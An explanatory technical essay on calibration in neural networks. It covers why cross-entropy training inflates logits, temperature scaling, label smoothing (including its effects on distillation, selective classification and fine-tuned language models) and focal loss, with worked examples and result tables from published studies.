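The most informative result in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is a training curve for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When the learning rate was cut tenfold at epoch 250, test error and test cross-entropy both dropped immediately. Test cross-entropy then got worse for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

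As in the linear case, growing logits can raise the loss on new data, and they can do so even while accuracy improves. Suppose that two-class predictions all have a gap of $s$ between their logits, and that a fraction $r$ of them are wrong. The mean cross-entropy is then

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}) + r s$$

If the classifier makes no errors on the training set, $r$ is zero, and increasing the gap from 1 to 3 lowers the training loss from 0.31 to 0.05. If the error rate on test images falls from 29% to 27% during the same increase, the test loss still rises from 0.60 to 0.86.

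Guo and colleagues essentially argue that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. This confidence carries over to test images because the network applies the same weights to them. If the network can't distinguish a test image from training images of the wrong class, it gives the wrong answer with the same high confidence.

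The mechanism explains why test cross-entropy rises but not why test error falls. Guo and colleagues say that overfitting to cross-entropy is "beneficial to classification accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the curve supports. Continued training at a lower learning rate could have both improved the features and inflated the logits, with only the better features raising accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

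If the logits $z$ are simply too large, one remedy is temperature scaling, which divides them all by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. After training, the practitioner freezes the weights and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

In a two-class example, a network makes 100 held-out predictions, each with logits of 4 and 0. Its confidence in each is 0.98, but only 80 are right. With $s = 4$ and $r = 0.2$, the formula above gives a mean cross-entropy of 0.82. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the logits differ by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, so the best temperature is 4/1.39, or about 2.9. Dividing the logits by this temperature changes them to 1.39 and 0, which lowers confidence to 0.80 and cross-entropy to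 0.50. The same 80 predictions are still right, because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher.

On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and test cross-entropy from 1.50 to 1.04, while test error stayed at 27.83%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, raised test error to 38.8% and ECE to 25.5%. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, which for 100 classes means fitting 10,100 numbers to 5,000 validation images. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction in this linear family that leaves every decision unchanged.

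A single temperature couldn't correct a network that was overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, because any temperature that helped with one would hurt with the other. Guo and colleagues also tried fitting a separate multiplier for each class, and the multipliers came out nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration in these networks therefore came from the overall scale of the logits, as one would expect if training had kept inflating them. The best temperature also rose throughout training on CIFAR-100.

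Rescaling also widens the gap between the two networks. Before rescaling, the ResNet's test cross-entropy is 1.50, only a little better than LeNet's 1.66. Afterwards, the ResNet's falls to 1.04 while LeNet's stays at 1.66, so overconfidence had cancelled most of the ResNet's advantage. Because practitioners can repair calibration after training, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error (the part of the loss that no remapping of the predictions can remove) and then calibrating. They report that this gives a lower final loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then calibrating.

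### Which cross-entropy does training lower?

Practitioners usually fit the temperature with the same loss that trained the network. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this seems paradoxical, since cross-entropy training is supposed to give good probabilities, yet a second round of cross-entropy fitting improves them a lot.

Temperature scaling uses the same loss as training, and the main difference is the data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the network gets at least one calibration example wrong, there is a single best temperature. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to zero. In the example above, halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap to 8. This cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003 on a training set with no errors, but raises it from 0.82 to 1.60 on the held-out set.

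Overconfidence on new data increases cross-entropy on that data. Simply dividing the ResNet's final-layer weights and biases by the best temperature would have cut its loss on new images by about 0.45, but training made the logits larger instead. This is good evidence against the claim that training optimizes for accurate probabilities about the world. Gradient descent followed the cross-entropy of the training set, and once the network had fitted that set, lowering its training loss further no longer meant lowering its loss on new images.

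*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) supports this by measuring calibration on both training and test data. Networks were often very well calibrated on their training data throughout training. A network that is 99% confident and 99% accurate on its training images is calibrated on them, and becomes overconfident on new images only if its accuracy drops more than its confidence. In the paper's experiments, the gap between test and training calibration error was no larger than the gap between test and training performance.

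It also considers the limiting case of an overparameterised network (one with more than enough weights to fit its training set) trained on cross-entropy forever. The network's confidence would approach 100% on every input, so its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by its error rate, and ECE would converge to test error. Dividing ECE by test error gives a rough idea of how close a network is to that limit. The ratios below come from the figures in Guo and colleagues. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

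| Network | Dataset | Training images | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | SVHN | 598,388 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.22 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 1.3 million | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 |

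The deepest networks in the table are much further from the limit than the 110-layer ones, and they had at least 13 times as many training images. This fits the view that overconfidence depends on how completely a network can fit its training set, not just on its size. But the evidence is weak because the difficulty of the datasets and the training recipes also differed.

Ordinary overfitting may not be the whole explanation either. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. They used noisy labels and a logistic loss with a weight penalty, a setup that let them calculate calibration exactly in the limit of large datasets and networks. Even with the optimal penalty, calibration error resembled double descent,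 in which error rises to a peak as a model grows and then falls again. Bigger models are therefore not always more overconfident, even in this simple setting.

Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2025 paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, which found that language models are reasonably well calibrated after pretraining on enormous datasets to predict the next piece of text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning then undermine this calibration. One would expect the good calibration after pretraining if cross-entropy training gives well-calibrated probabilities whenever training loss and population loss stay close.

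### Logit size under squared error

If cross-entropy is what makes logits grow, a loss with a finite target should produce smaller ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, compares cross-entropy directly with squared error, using a predictive coding network. This type of network adjusts its internal activity over several rounds to reduce the mismatch between its layers. Cacioli trained it on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs with each loss at the output, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

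| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Length of the logit vector | 11.52 | 0.78 |
| Logit margin | 2.69 | 0.49 |

The logit vectors were about 15 times longer under cross-entropy than under squared error, with nearly the same accuracy. Much of this difference follows from the definitions of the two losses. Squared error is lowest when the network outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, a vector of length 1, and it rises if the outputs go further. Cross-entropy on the same labels has no such target. The factor of 15 overstates the effect on confidence, because the length of the vector includes anything added equally to all ten logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. The margin, which matters more for confidence, was about 5.5 times larger.

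Cacioli then divided the cross-entropy networks' logits by about 15 to match the scale of the squared-error networks' logits. Every prediction stayed the same, but confidence became a poorer guide to which predictions were right. The chance that a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

This is possible because temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each example, but not the order of confidence across examples. At a temperature of 1, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79 and logits of (1, 0, −10) give 0.73. At a temperature of 4 the figures are 0.45 and 0.54, so the second example is now the more confident one. Some of the information in a network's confidence depends on the scale of its logits, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the extra size as waste. (A temperature of 15 is far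 more than calibration would normally call for, and at a temperature of 2 the figure was still 0.83.)

This preprint provides only limited evidence, because it comes from a single independent researcher and covers one small network of an unusual type, with 2.1 million weights, on one dataset. Cacioli preregistered the main hypotheses, but they concerned a different question, and the temperature test came afterwards.

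### Newer architectures and current classifiers

The pattern seen in 2017 did not hold for all later models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and altered versions of it. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, especially Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also uses no convolutions. These models remained better calibrated than older designs even after temperature scaling.

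Within most model families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the effect was small next to the gain in accuracy. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. Minderer and colleagues also calculated the total penalty each model would incur if it could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. For this pair, the larger model's total was lower in every case they tested.

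Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining a family of ResNets on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million made them more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. This seems to count against the idea that overconfidence comes from fitting a limited training set, but all of these models were then trained further on the ImageNet training set, which could again push training loss below population loss regardless of the amount of pretraining data. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, much like late training in the 2017 curve. The researchers speculate that architecture explains most of the differences in calibration between model families.

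They also show that the bias in binned estimates of ECE can affect comparisons between models, since it varies with the model's accuracy and the number of bins. For one family of networks, changing the number of bins reversed whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Small differences in ECE between models with very different accuracy are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

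Some more recent classifiers are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, so if it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated before temperature scaling, which lowered its ECE from 0.038 to 0.021.

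Underconfidence is unexpected if training keeps pushing logits up, and Hekler and colleagues did not isolate its cause. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and regularisation as candidates. Label smoothing, which changes the targets so that the best logits are finite, is a plausible cause. The one strongly underconfident family in the 2021 comparison was also the only one trained with it. If label smoothing is the cause, these results aren't evidence against the mechanism that Guo and colleagues proposed, because the models' training did not reward ever-higher confidence.

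Underconfidence can also be mistaken for robustness. As Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs more severely, the newer models became less accurate but their ECE improved. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which cancelled some of the initial underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in an underconfident model family and argued that such models are simply biased towards a certain amount of corruption. A temperature fitted on clean images can therefore worsen calibration on other images. On the most severely corrupted images, it left EVA's ECE 0.034 higher than it was without rescaling.

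Training recipe seems to affect how these models respond to corruption more than architecture does. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, expected calibration error (ECE) rose along with the error rate, as it had in older networks.

Overconfidence remains the standard complaint about networks trained on smaller datasets with plain cross-entropy. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) starts from this problem and adds a penalty to cross-entropy for giving different probabilities to examples with similar internal features. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several text and tabular datasets, the penalty improved test cross-entropy in all eleven main settings. Horowitz and Gal also prove that averaging the predictions of neighbouring examples can remove only the errors on which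 the neighbours differ. If a network is too confident by 0.1 on two similar images, averaging leaves both too confident by 0.1. Uniform overconfidence needs a correction to the overall scale, and their method did best relative to other training methods when they also applied temperature scaling.

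## Label smoothing, which gives logits a finite target

Temperature scaling shrinks the logits after training has inflated them, whereas label smoothing changes the training labels so that very large logits raise the loss instead of lowering it. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to train an image network called Inception, and it soon became common in image classification, speech recognition and machine translation.

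A hard label gives a target of 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, including the correct one:

$$t_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for every other class}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is still a cross-entropy, $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, and its gradient with respect to each logit is still $p_k - t_k$. But softmax can reach a probability of 0.91 with finite logits, whereas it can never reach 1. The gradient vanishes when every probability equals its target. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, this happens when

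$$z_c - z_k = \log \frac{1 - \alpha + \alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the best gap is 4.51 with 10 classes and 9.11 with 1,000. As $\alpha$ goes to zero the gap goes to infinity, which is the hard-label case. (Some papers spread $\alpha$ over the wrong classes only, which lowers the ten-class gap slightly, to 4.39.)

The table gives the loss on one correctly classified example with ten classes, when all nine wrong logits are equal:

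| Gap between correct and wrong logits | Loss, hard label | Loss, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.51 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

The network classifies the example correctly in every row. With a hard label, increasing the gap always lowers the loss, but with a smoothed label, once the gap is well beyond 4.51, each additional unit raises the loss by about 0.09. Gradient descent then makes the network less confident in a correct answer.

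Label smoothing also affects the logits of the incorrect classes. With hard labels, differences among these logits have almost no effect on the loss as long as they are all far below the correct one. With smoothing, the loss is lowest only when they are all equal, so the ideal output for a photograph of a cat has the same logit for "dog" as for "truck".

The smoothed loss is no longer a proper scoring rule for the original labels. If there are two classes and "cat" is the right label for 70% of identical-looking photographs, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05, or 0.68. For a photograph that is certainly a cat, it is lowest at 0.95. A network that fitted these targets perfectly on the whole population would be underconfident. But networks fit a limited training set and tend to be overconfident on new data, so the two errors can partly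 cancel.

### Calibration and tight clusters

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared image networks trained with hard and smoothed labels. The smoothed labels used $\alpha = 0.1$, except for the CIFAR-100 calibration figure, which used 0.05. The last column shows the hard-label network after temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed | ECE, hard with temperature |
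|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 86.8% | 86.7% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 72.1% | 72.7% | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

Smoothing improved calibration a lot but accuracy very little. Only the CIFAR-100 network became more accurate, by 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.3 points on each accuracy. In earlier work, smoothing had reduced Szegedy and colleagues' ImageNet error rate from 23.1% to 22.8% and one speech recognition system's word error rate from 8.9% to 7.0%.

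Müller and colleagues also looked at the penultimate layer, whose features the final layer multiplies by one weight vector per class to get the logits. They treat each weight vector $w_k$ as a template for its class. The squared distance from the features $x$ to a template is

$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a larger logit $x \cdot w_k$ means the features lie closer to the template for class $k$. If the wrong classes all have equal logits, the features are therefore equally far from all of their templates.

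To see whether training had this effect, they chose three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through the three templates. With hard labels, each class formed a broad cloud, but with smoothed labels the training examples formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. In the CIFAR-10 networks, smoothing changed the features in this way while leaving accuracy nearly the same.

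These tight clusters gave every training example almost the same confidence. On validation images, however, the clusters spread out towards the centre of the triangle, which gave a full range of confidences and good calibration.

### Clustering instead of the widest margin

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, explain the clustering for linear classifiers, and show that it isn't peculiar to label smoothing. For two classes, they add a convex penalty $f$ on the logit to the logistic loss:

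$$\ell(u) = (1-\alpha)\log(1 + e^{-u}) + \alpha f(u)$$

Here $u$ is the margin of an example and $f$ is a penalty symmetric around zero. Label smoothing corresponds to one choice of $f$, and $f(u) = u^2$ is another. With either penalty, the loss on an example is lowest at a finite margin $u^*$. For two-class smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$, $u^*$ is $\log 19$, or about 2.94.

Plain cross-entropy leads gradient descent to the widest margin, with only the closest examples determining the direction of the weights. With a finite target, an example far on the correct side also matters, because its margin is too large and the loss falls if it shrinks. A small dataset shows the difference. Take three examples, all labelled positive, at (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 3), and a linear classifier without an intercept:

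| | Limiting direction or solution | Margins of the three examples | Score of a new point at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | direction of (0.8, 0.4) | 1, 1.2 and 2, times a growing factor | negative |
| Smoothed labels | (2.94, 0) | 2.94, 2.94 and 2.94 | 2.94 |

The first feature is the same for every example, so using it alone puts all three margins exactly at their target. The maximum-margin classifier also uses the second feature, because that increases the smallest margin relative to the length of the weights. If the second feature is noise and the new point is positive, label smoothing classifies the point correctly and plain cross-entropy does not. But ignoring the second feature could be a mistake if it is informative.

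Usually no weight vector can put every margin on target, and the classifier has to compromise. Beck and colleagues work out the compromise for Gaussian data. Suppose that the inputs, with signs flipped so that every label is positive, have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The margins are then Gaussian too, with mean $m = w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $s = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, and the expected loss depends on nothing else. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number changes $m$ and $s$ in proportion, so the ratio $s/m$ depends only on the direction of $w$. For any given mean, a larger spread raises the average of a convex loss. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest $s/m$, whichever penalty is used:

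$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 classifier that uses the direction in which the classes are furthest apart relative to the spread within them. If the loss is quadratic, $a(u - u^*)^2$, its average is $a s^2 + a(m - u^*)^2$, which again depends only on the mean $m$ and the spread $s$. The result then holds for any data distribution, using the training set's mean and covariance, as long as there are more examples than input dimensions.

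Any smooth loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, though label smoothing isn't quadratic and real data aren't Gaussian. In simulations with heavier-tailed noise and the penalty $u^2$, the direction of the weights jumped as soon as $\alpha$ was above zero and then changed little as $\alpha$ increased, while their length kept changing. After the jump, the direction changed more when the tails were heavier. So whether there is a penalty influences which classifier results more than the penalty's strength does, and the strength mostly determines how large the logits are. With a very weak penalty, though, gradient descent can spend a long time near the solution for plain cross-entropy before moving toward the penalized one.

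The new direction can improve accuracy considerably. In one setting that Beck and colleagues analyse, one input direction identifies the class without any noise and all the others are pure noise. Penalised training reaches perfect accuracy on new data whenever there are more examples than dimensions, while for plain cross-entropy the threshold is two examples per dimension. When the informative direction is noisy too, which method is more accurate depends on the amounts of noise. Beck and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of an 18-layer ResNet, and accuracy again jumped with a small penalty and then levelled off. The theory doesn't cover networks that learn their features during training, where label smoothing is normally used.

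### The dispute over distillation

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher network gives each class. These probabilities carry more information than labels because they show which wrong classes an image resembles. Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes toward equal probabilities, so it could make a teacher more accurate but less useful for distillation.

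Müller and colleagues first noticed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard labels and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%. Since both dropout and smoothing changed, this comparison can't show by itself which change hurt the student.

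The result is clearer on CIFAR-10, where students of hard-label teachers did better than students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than the directly trained students, and sometimes did worse, even though smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which of 600 training images the network had received. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing, to slightly more than $\log 2$, which is just enough to tell two classes apart.

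Losing that information may not harm label prediction. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) proves that smoothing can produce outputs that keep as much information about the label as possible for the amount they keep about the input. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible model and a training set in which no input appears with two different labels. Under those conditions, a dog's resemblance to a cat adds no information about the recorded label "dog", although a student network could still learn from it. Smoothing also tends to make features less useful for other tasks.

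Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, rejected the conclusion that smoothed teachers are worse. They agreed that smoothing erases information, but argued that this matters mainly for classes that are easy to tell apart, such as a poodle and a tench (a freshwater fish). For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, the tighter clusters are further apart and easier to separate. In their experiments, students of smoothed teachers had higher training loss but similar or better validation accuracy.

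Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attributed the disagreement to temperature. Distillation often divides the logits of both networks by a temperature $T$ to make the small probabilities larger. With ten classes and a gap of 4.51, raising $T$ from 1 to 3 lowers the teacher's probability for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.33. They found that the student inherits the wider separation between similar classes at $T = 1$, but that at higher temperatures its features for each class move towards those of similar classes, which cancels the benefit. They recommend using a smoothed teacher with $T = 1$.

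The temperature explanation is consistent with the MNIST result, because the student there matched the teacher's logits under a squared loss, which Müller and colleagues describe as equivalent to a high temperature. It fits the CIFAR-10 result less well, since their smoothed teachers already used $T = 1$. One possible reason for that result is that the hard-label teachers could use higher temperatures, which worked better for them. Another is that CIFAR-10 has few classes as similar as two kinds of poodle, so there was less to gain from separating similar classes. Whether smoothing a teacher helps seems to depend on the classes and the temperature, not only on the teacher's accuracy.

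### Knowing when to abstain

A selective classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, so that a doctor, for example, can look at the difficult cases. Its coverage is the share of examples it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those. The risk at a given coverage depends on the order of the confidences. A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still rank many wrong answers above right ones.

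Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes. They varied only $\alpha$. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when nearly all predictions were accepted, but raised it when only the most confident ones were. On ImageNet, keeping the error rate among accepted predictions to 1% meant rejecting nearly all predictions from every smoothed network.

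The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and let each network answer the 10% of images, 9,088 in all, on which it was most confident. These are the numbers of wrong answers:

| $\alpha$ | ResNet, photographs | ResNet, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
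| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the usual setting, the ResNet made 470 errors on its most confident answers, compared with 168 without smoothing.

This is surprising at first, because smoothing the targets lowers every top probability without changing their order. A network that fitted the smoothed targets equally well everywhere would rank its answers exactly as before. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to uneven fit. Subtracting the hard-label gradient from the smoothed one leaves the extra downward push that smoothing puts on the highest logit:

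$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose that a network is equally confident in two answers, one of a kind that is right 95% of the time and one of a kind that is right 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for the first and 0.040 for the second. Smoothing holds back the reliable answer more than twice as strongly, so the unreliable one can end up ranked higher.

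Their measurements on new images are consistent with this. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed networks had higher top logits when they were wrong than when they were right, so their top logits contain information about errors that the confidence doesn't. The ResNet trained on hard labels showed little difference.

Logit normalisation uses this information by dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and ranking answers by the highest result. That result tends to be lower when the top logit is unusually high for a given confidence. This method recovered most of the lost performance in the smoothed networks and did little for the others. The logits therefore still contained the information needed to spot many errors, though the usual measure of confidence no longer reflected it.

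Smoothing hurt less on small tabular datasets, perhaps because networks fit simple data more evenly. Xia and colleagues also note that many published image classifiers with high accuracy and poor selective performance used label smoothing. They suggest smoothing is one of several causes, since those models' training recipes also differed in other ways.

### Fine-tuned language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and training lowers the cross-entropy on the next token. With 256,000 tokens and label smoothing of $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the correct token's logit is 14.65 above each of the others.

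Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good answers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this fine-tuning made several open models overconfident, and tested smoothing as a remedy. These are some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the name of the fine-tuning dataset in brackets:

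| Model | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Alpaca) | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B (OpenHermes) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B (Tulu3) | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B (Tulu3) | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Calibration improved in every reported combination of model, fine-tuning data and test, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. On one other test, two models have identical figures throughout, which looks like a copying error. The improvement carried over from writing answers to choosing among fixed options.

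Smoothing had much less effect in smaller LLaMA3 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with few features in its final layer and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability very strongly on one token, so it has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. They prove a lower limit on how spread out the predictions can be, and this limit rises with vocabulary size and falls with the number of features.

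Gemma2-2B is hard to reconcile with this argument. It is small and has a very large vocabulary, yet it was the worst calibrated model in the table before smoothing and improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its cap on logit size, which they say lets small models become overconfident. But by their own formula, smaller logits should spread the predictions out more, so the explanation seems incomplete.

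In practice, some memory-saving methods for computing cross-entropy over a large vocabulary also don't support smoothing, because the smoothed loss includes the sum of all the logits as well as the correct one. Huang and colleagues wrote code that computes the smoothed loss and its gradients in about 1.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 gigabytes for a standard implementation.

### Better translations with a worse cross-entropy

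Label smoothing can improve machine translation while worsening the ordinary cross-entropy. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues found that smoothing raised an English-to-German model's BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match human ones, from 25.3 to 25.8. It also worsened perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, from 4.67 to 4.92.

Müller and colleagues asked whether better calibration explained the higher BLEU score. This was plausible because a translation system uses the probabilities to search for the best sentence. Raising the temperature of the hard-label model improved its translations slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed model. The hard-label model also had lower cross-entropy than the smoothed model at every temperature they tried. Smoothing had therefore changed something other than the scale of the logits.

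Training on smoothed labels lowered the smoothed loss but left the ordinary cross-entropy higher than hard-label training did. This is evidence against the idea that training aims to minimize cross-entropy on the recorded labels whatever loss people use. Smoothing also stopped the loss from rewarding unlimited growth in the logits, but made it reward the network for making every wrong class equally unlikely, which accuracy doesn't require either.

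Within a training run, the weights follow the gradient of whichever loss is used. BLEU, like accuracy, affects the outcome only through the people who choose $\alpha$ and keep label smoothing when it improves results. The higher BLEU score therefore doesn't show that training was aimed at good translations. Training can be described as pursuing the smoothed loss, but the logit gradient $p_k - t_k$ predicts the same finite logits without assuming any aim.

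## Focal loss, which weakens the pull on confident examples

Label smoothing stops the growth of logits by changing the labels. Focal loss keeps the hard labels and shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where the practitioner chooses $\gamma$, often between 1 and 3. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy.

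Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection. A detector classifies many regions of each picture, and nearly all of them are background. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 100,000 background regions and 0.1 on ten regions that contain objects. Under cross-entropy, the background adds about 1,005 to the total loss and the objects add 23, so training mostly improves predictions that are already right. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the background adds 0.1 and the objects add 18.7.

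### The gradient factor

Differentiating the loss with respect to $p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{focal}}}{\partial p} = -\frac{1}{p}\Big[(1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p\Big]$$

The derivative of cross-entropy is $-1/p$, so the bracket is the factor, $g(p, \gamma)$, by which focal loss multiplies it. Since $p$ depends on the weights in the same way under both losses, the chain rule multiplies the gradient for every weight by this same factor, and the gradient for each logit becomes $g(p,\gamma)\,(p_k - t_k)$.

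| Probability of correct class | Factor, $\gamma = 1$ | Factor, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.000004 |

For $\gamma = 1$, the factor simplifies to $1 - p - p\log p$, which equals 1 when $\log p = -1$, at a probability of about 0.37. Focal loss pulls slightly harder than cross-entropy below that probability and more weakly above it, with about a fifth of cross-entropy's strength at 0.9. With $\gamma = 3$, an example at 0.9 has almost no influence. But the factor stays positive for every $p$ below 1, so focal loss still rewards more confidence in every correct answer.

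### Calibration and weight size in trained networks

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, used focal loss to reduce overconfidence. They first trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy to find out why test loss rises late in training. The average test loss rose after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. The whole increase came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but the number of training images in the highest confidence band still grew by epoch 350.

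Training the same network with focal loss made the loss on misclassified test images rise much less. The loss on correctly classified images was higher than under cross-entropy, because the network was also less confident when it was right.

They then compared losses on eleven pairs of dataset and network, covering images, news articles and film reviews. These are some of the results for $\gamma = 3$, with ECE before and after temperature scaling:

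| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% → 3.4% | 5.1% → 2.0% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.1% → 4.4% | 8.6% → 4.0% | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% → 1.4% | 1.5% → 1.4% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% → 5.5% | 1.9% → 1.9% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
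| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.9% → 2.4% | 8.7% → 3.5% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
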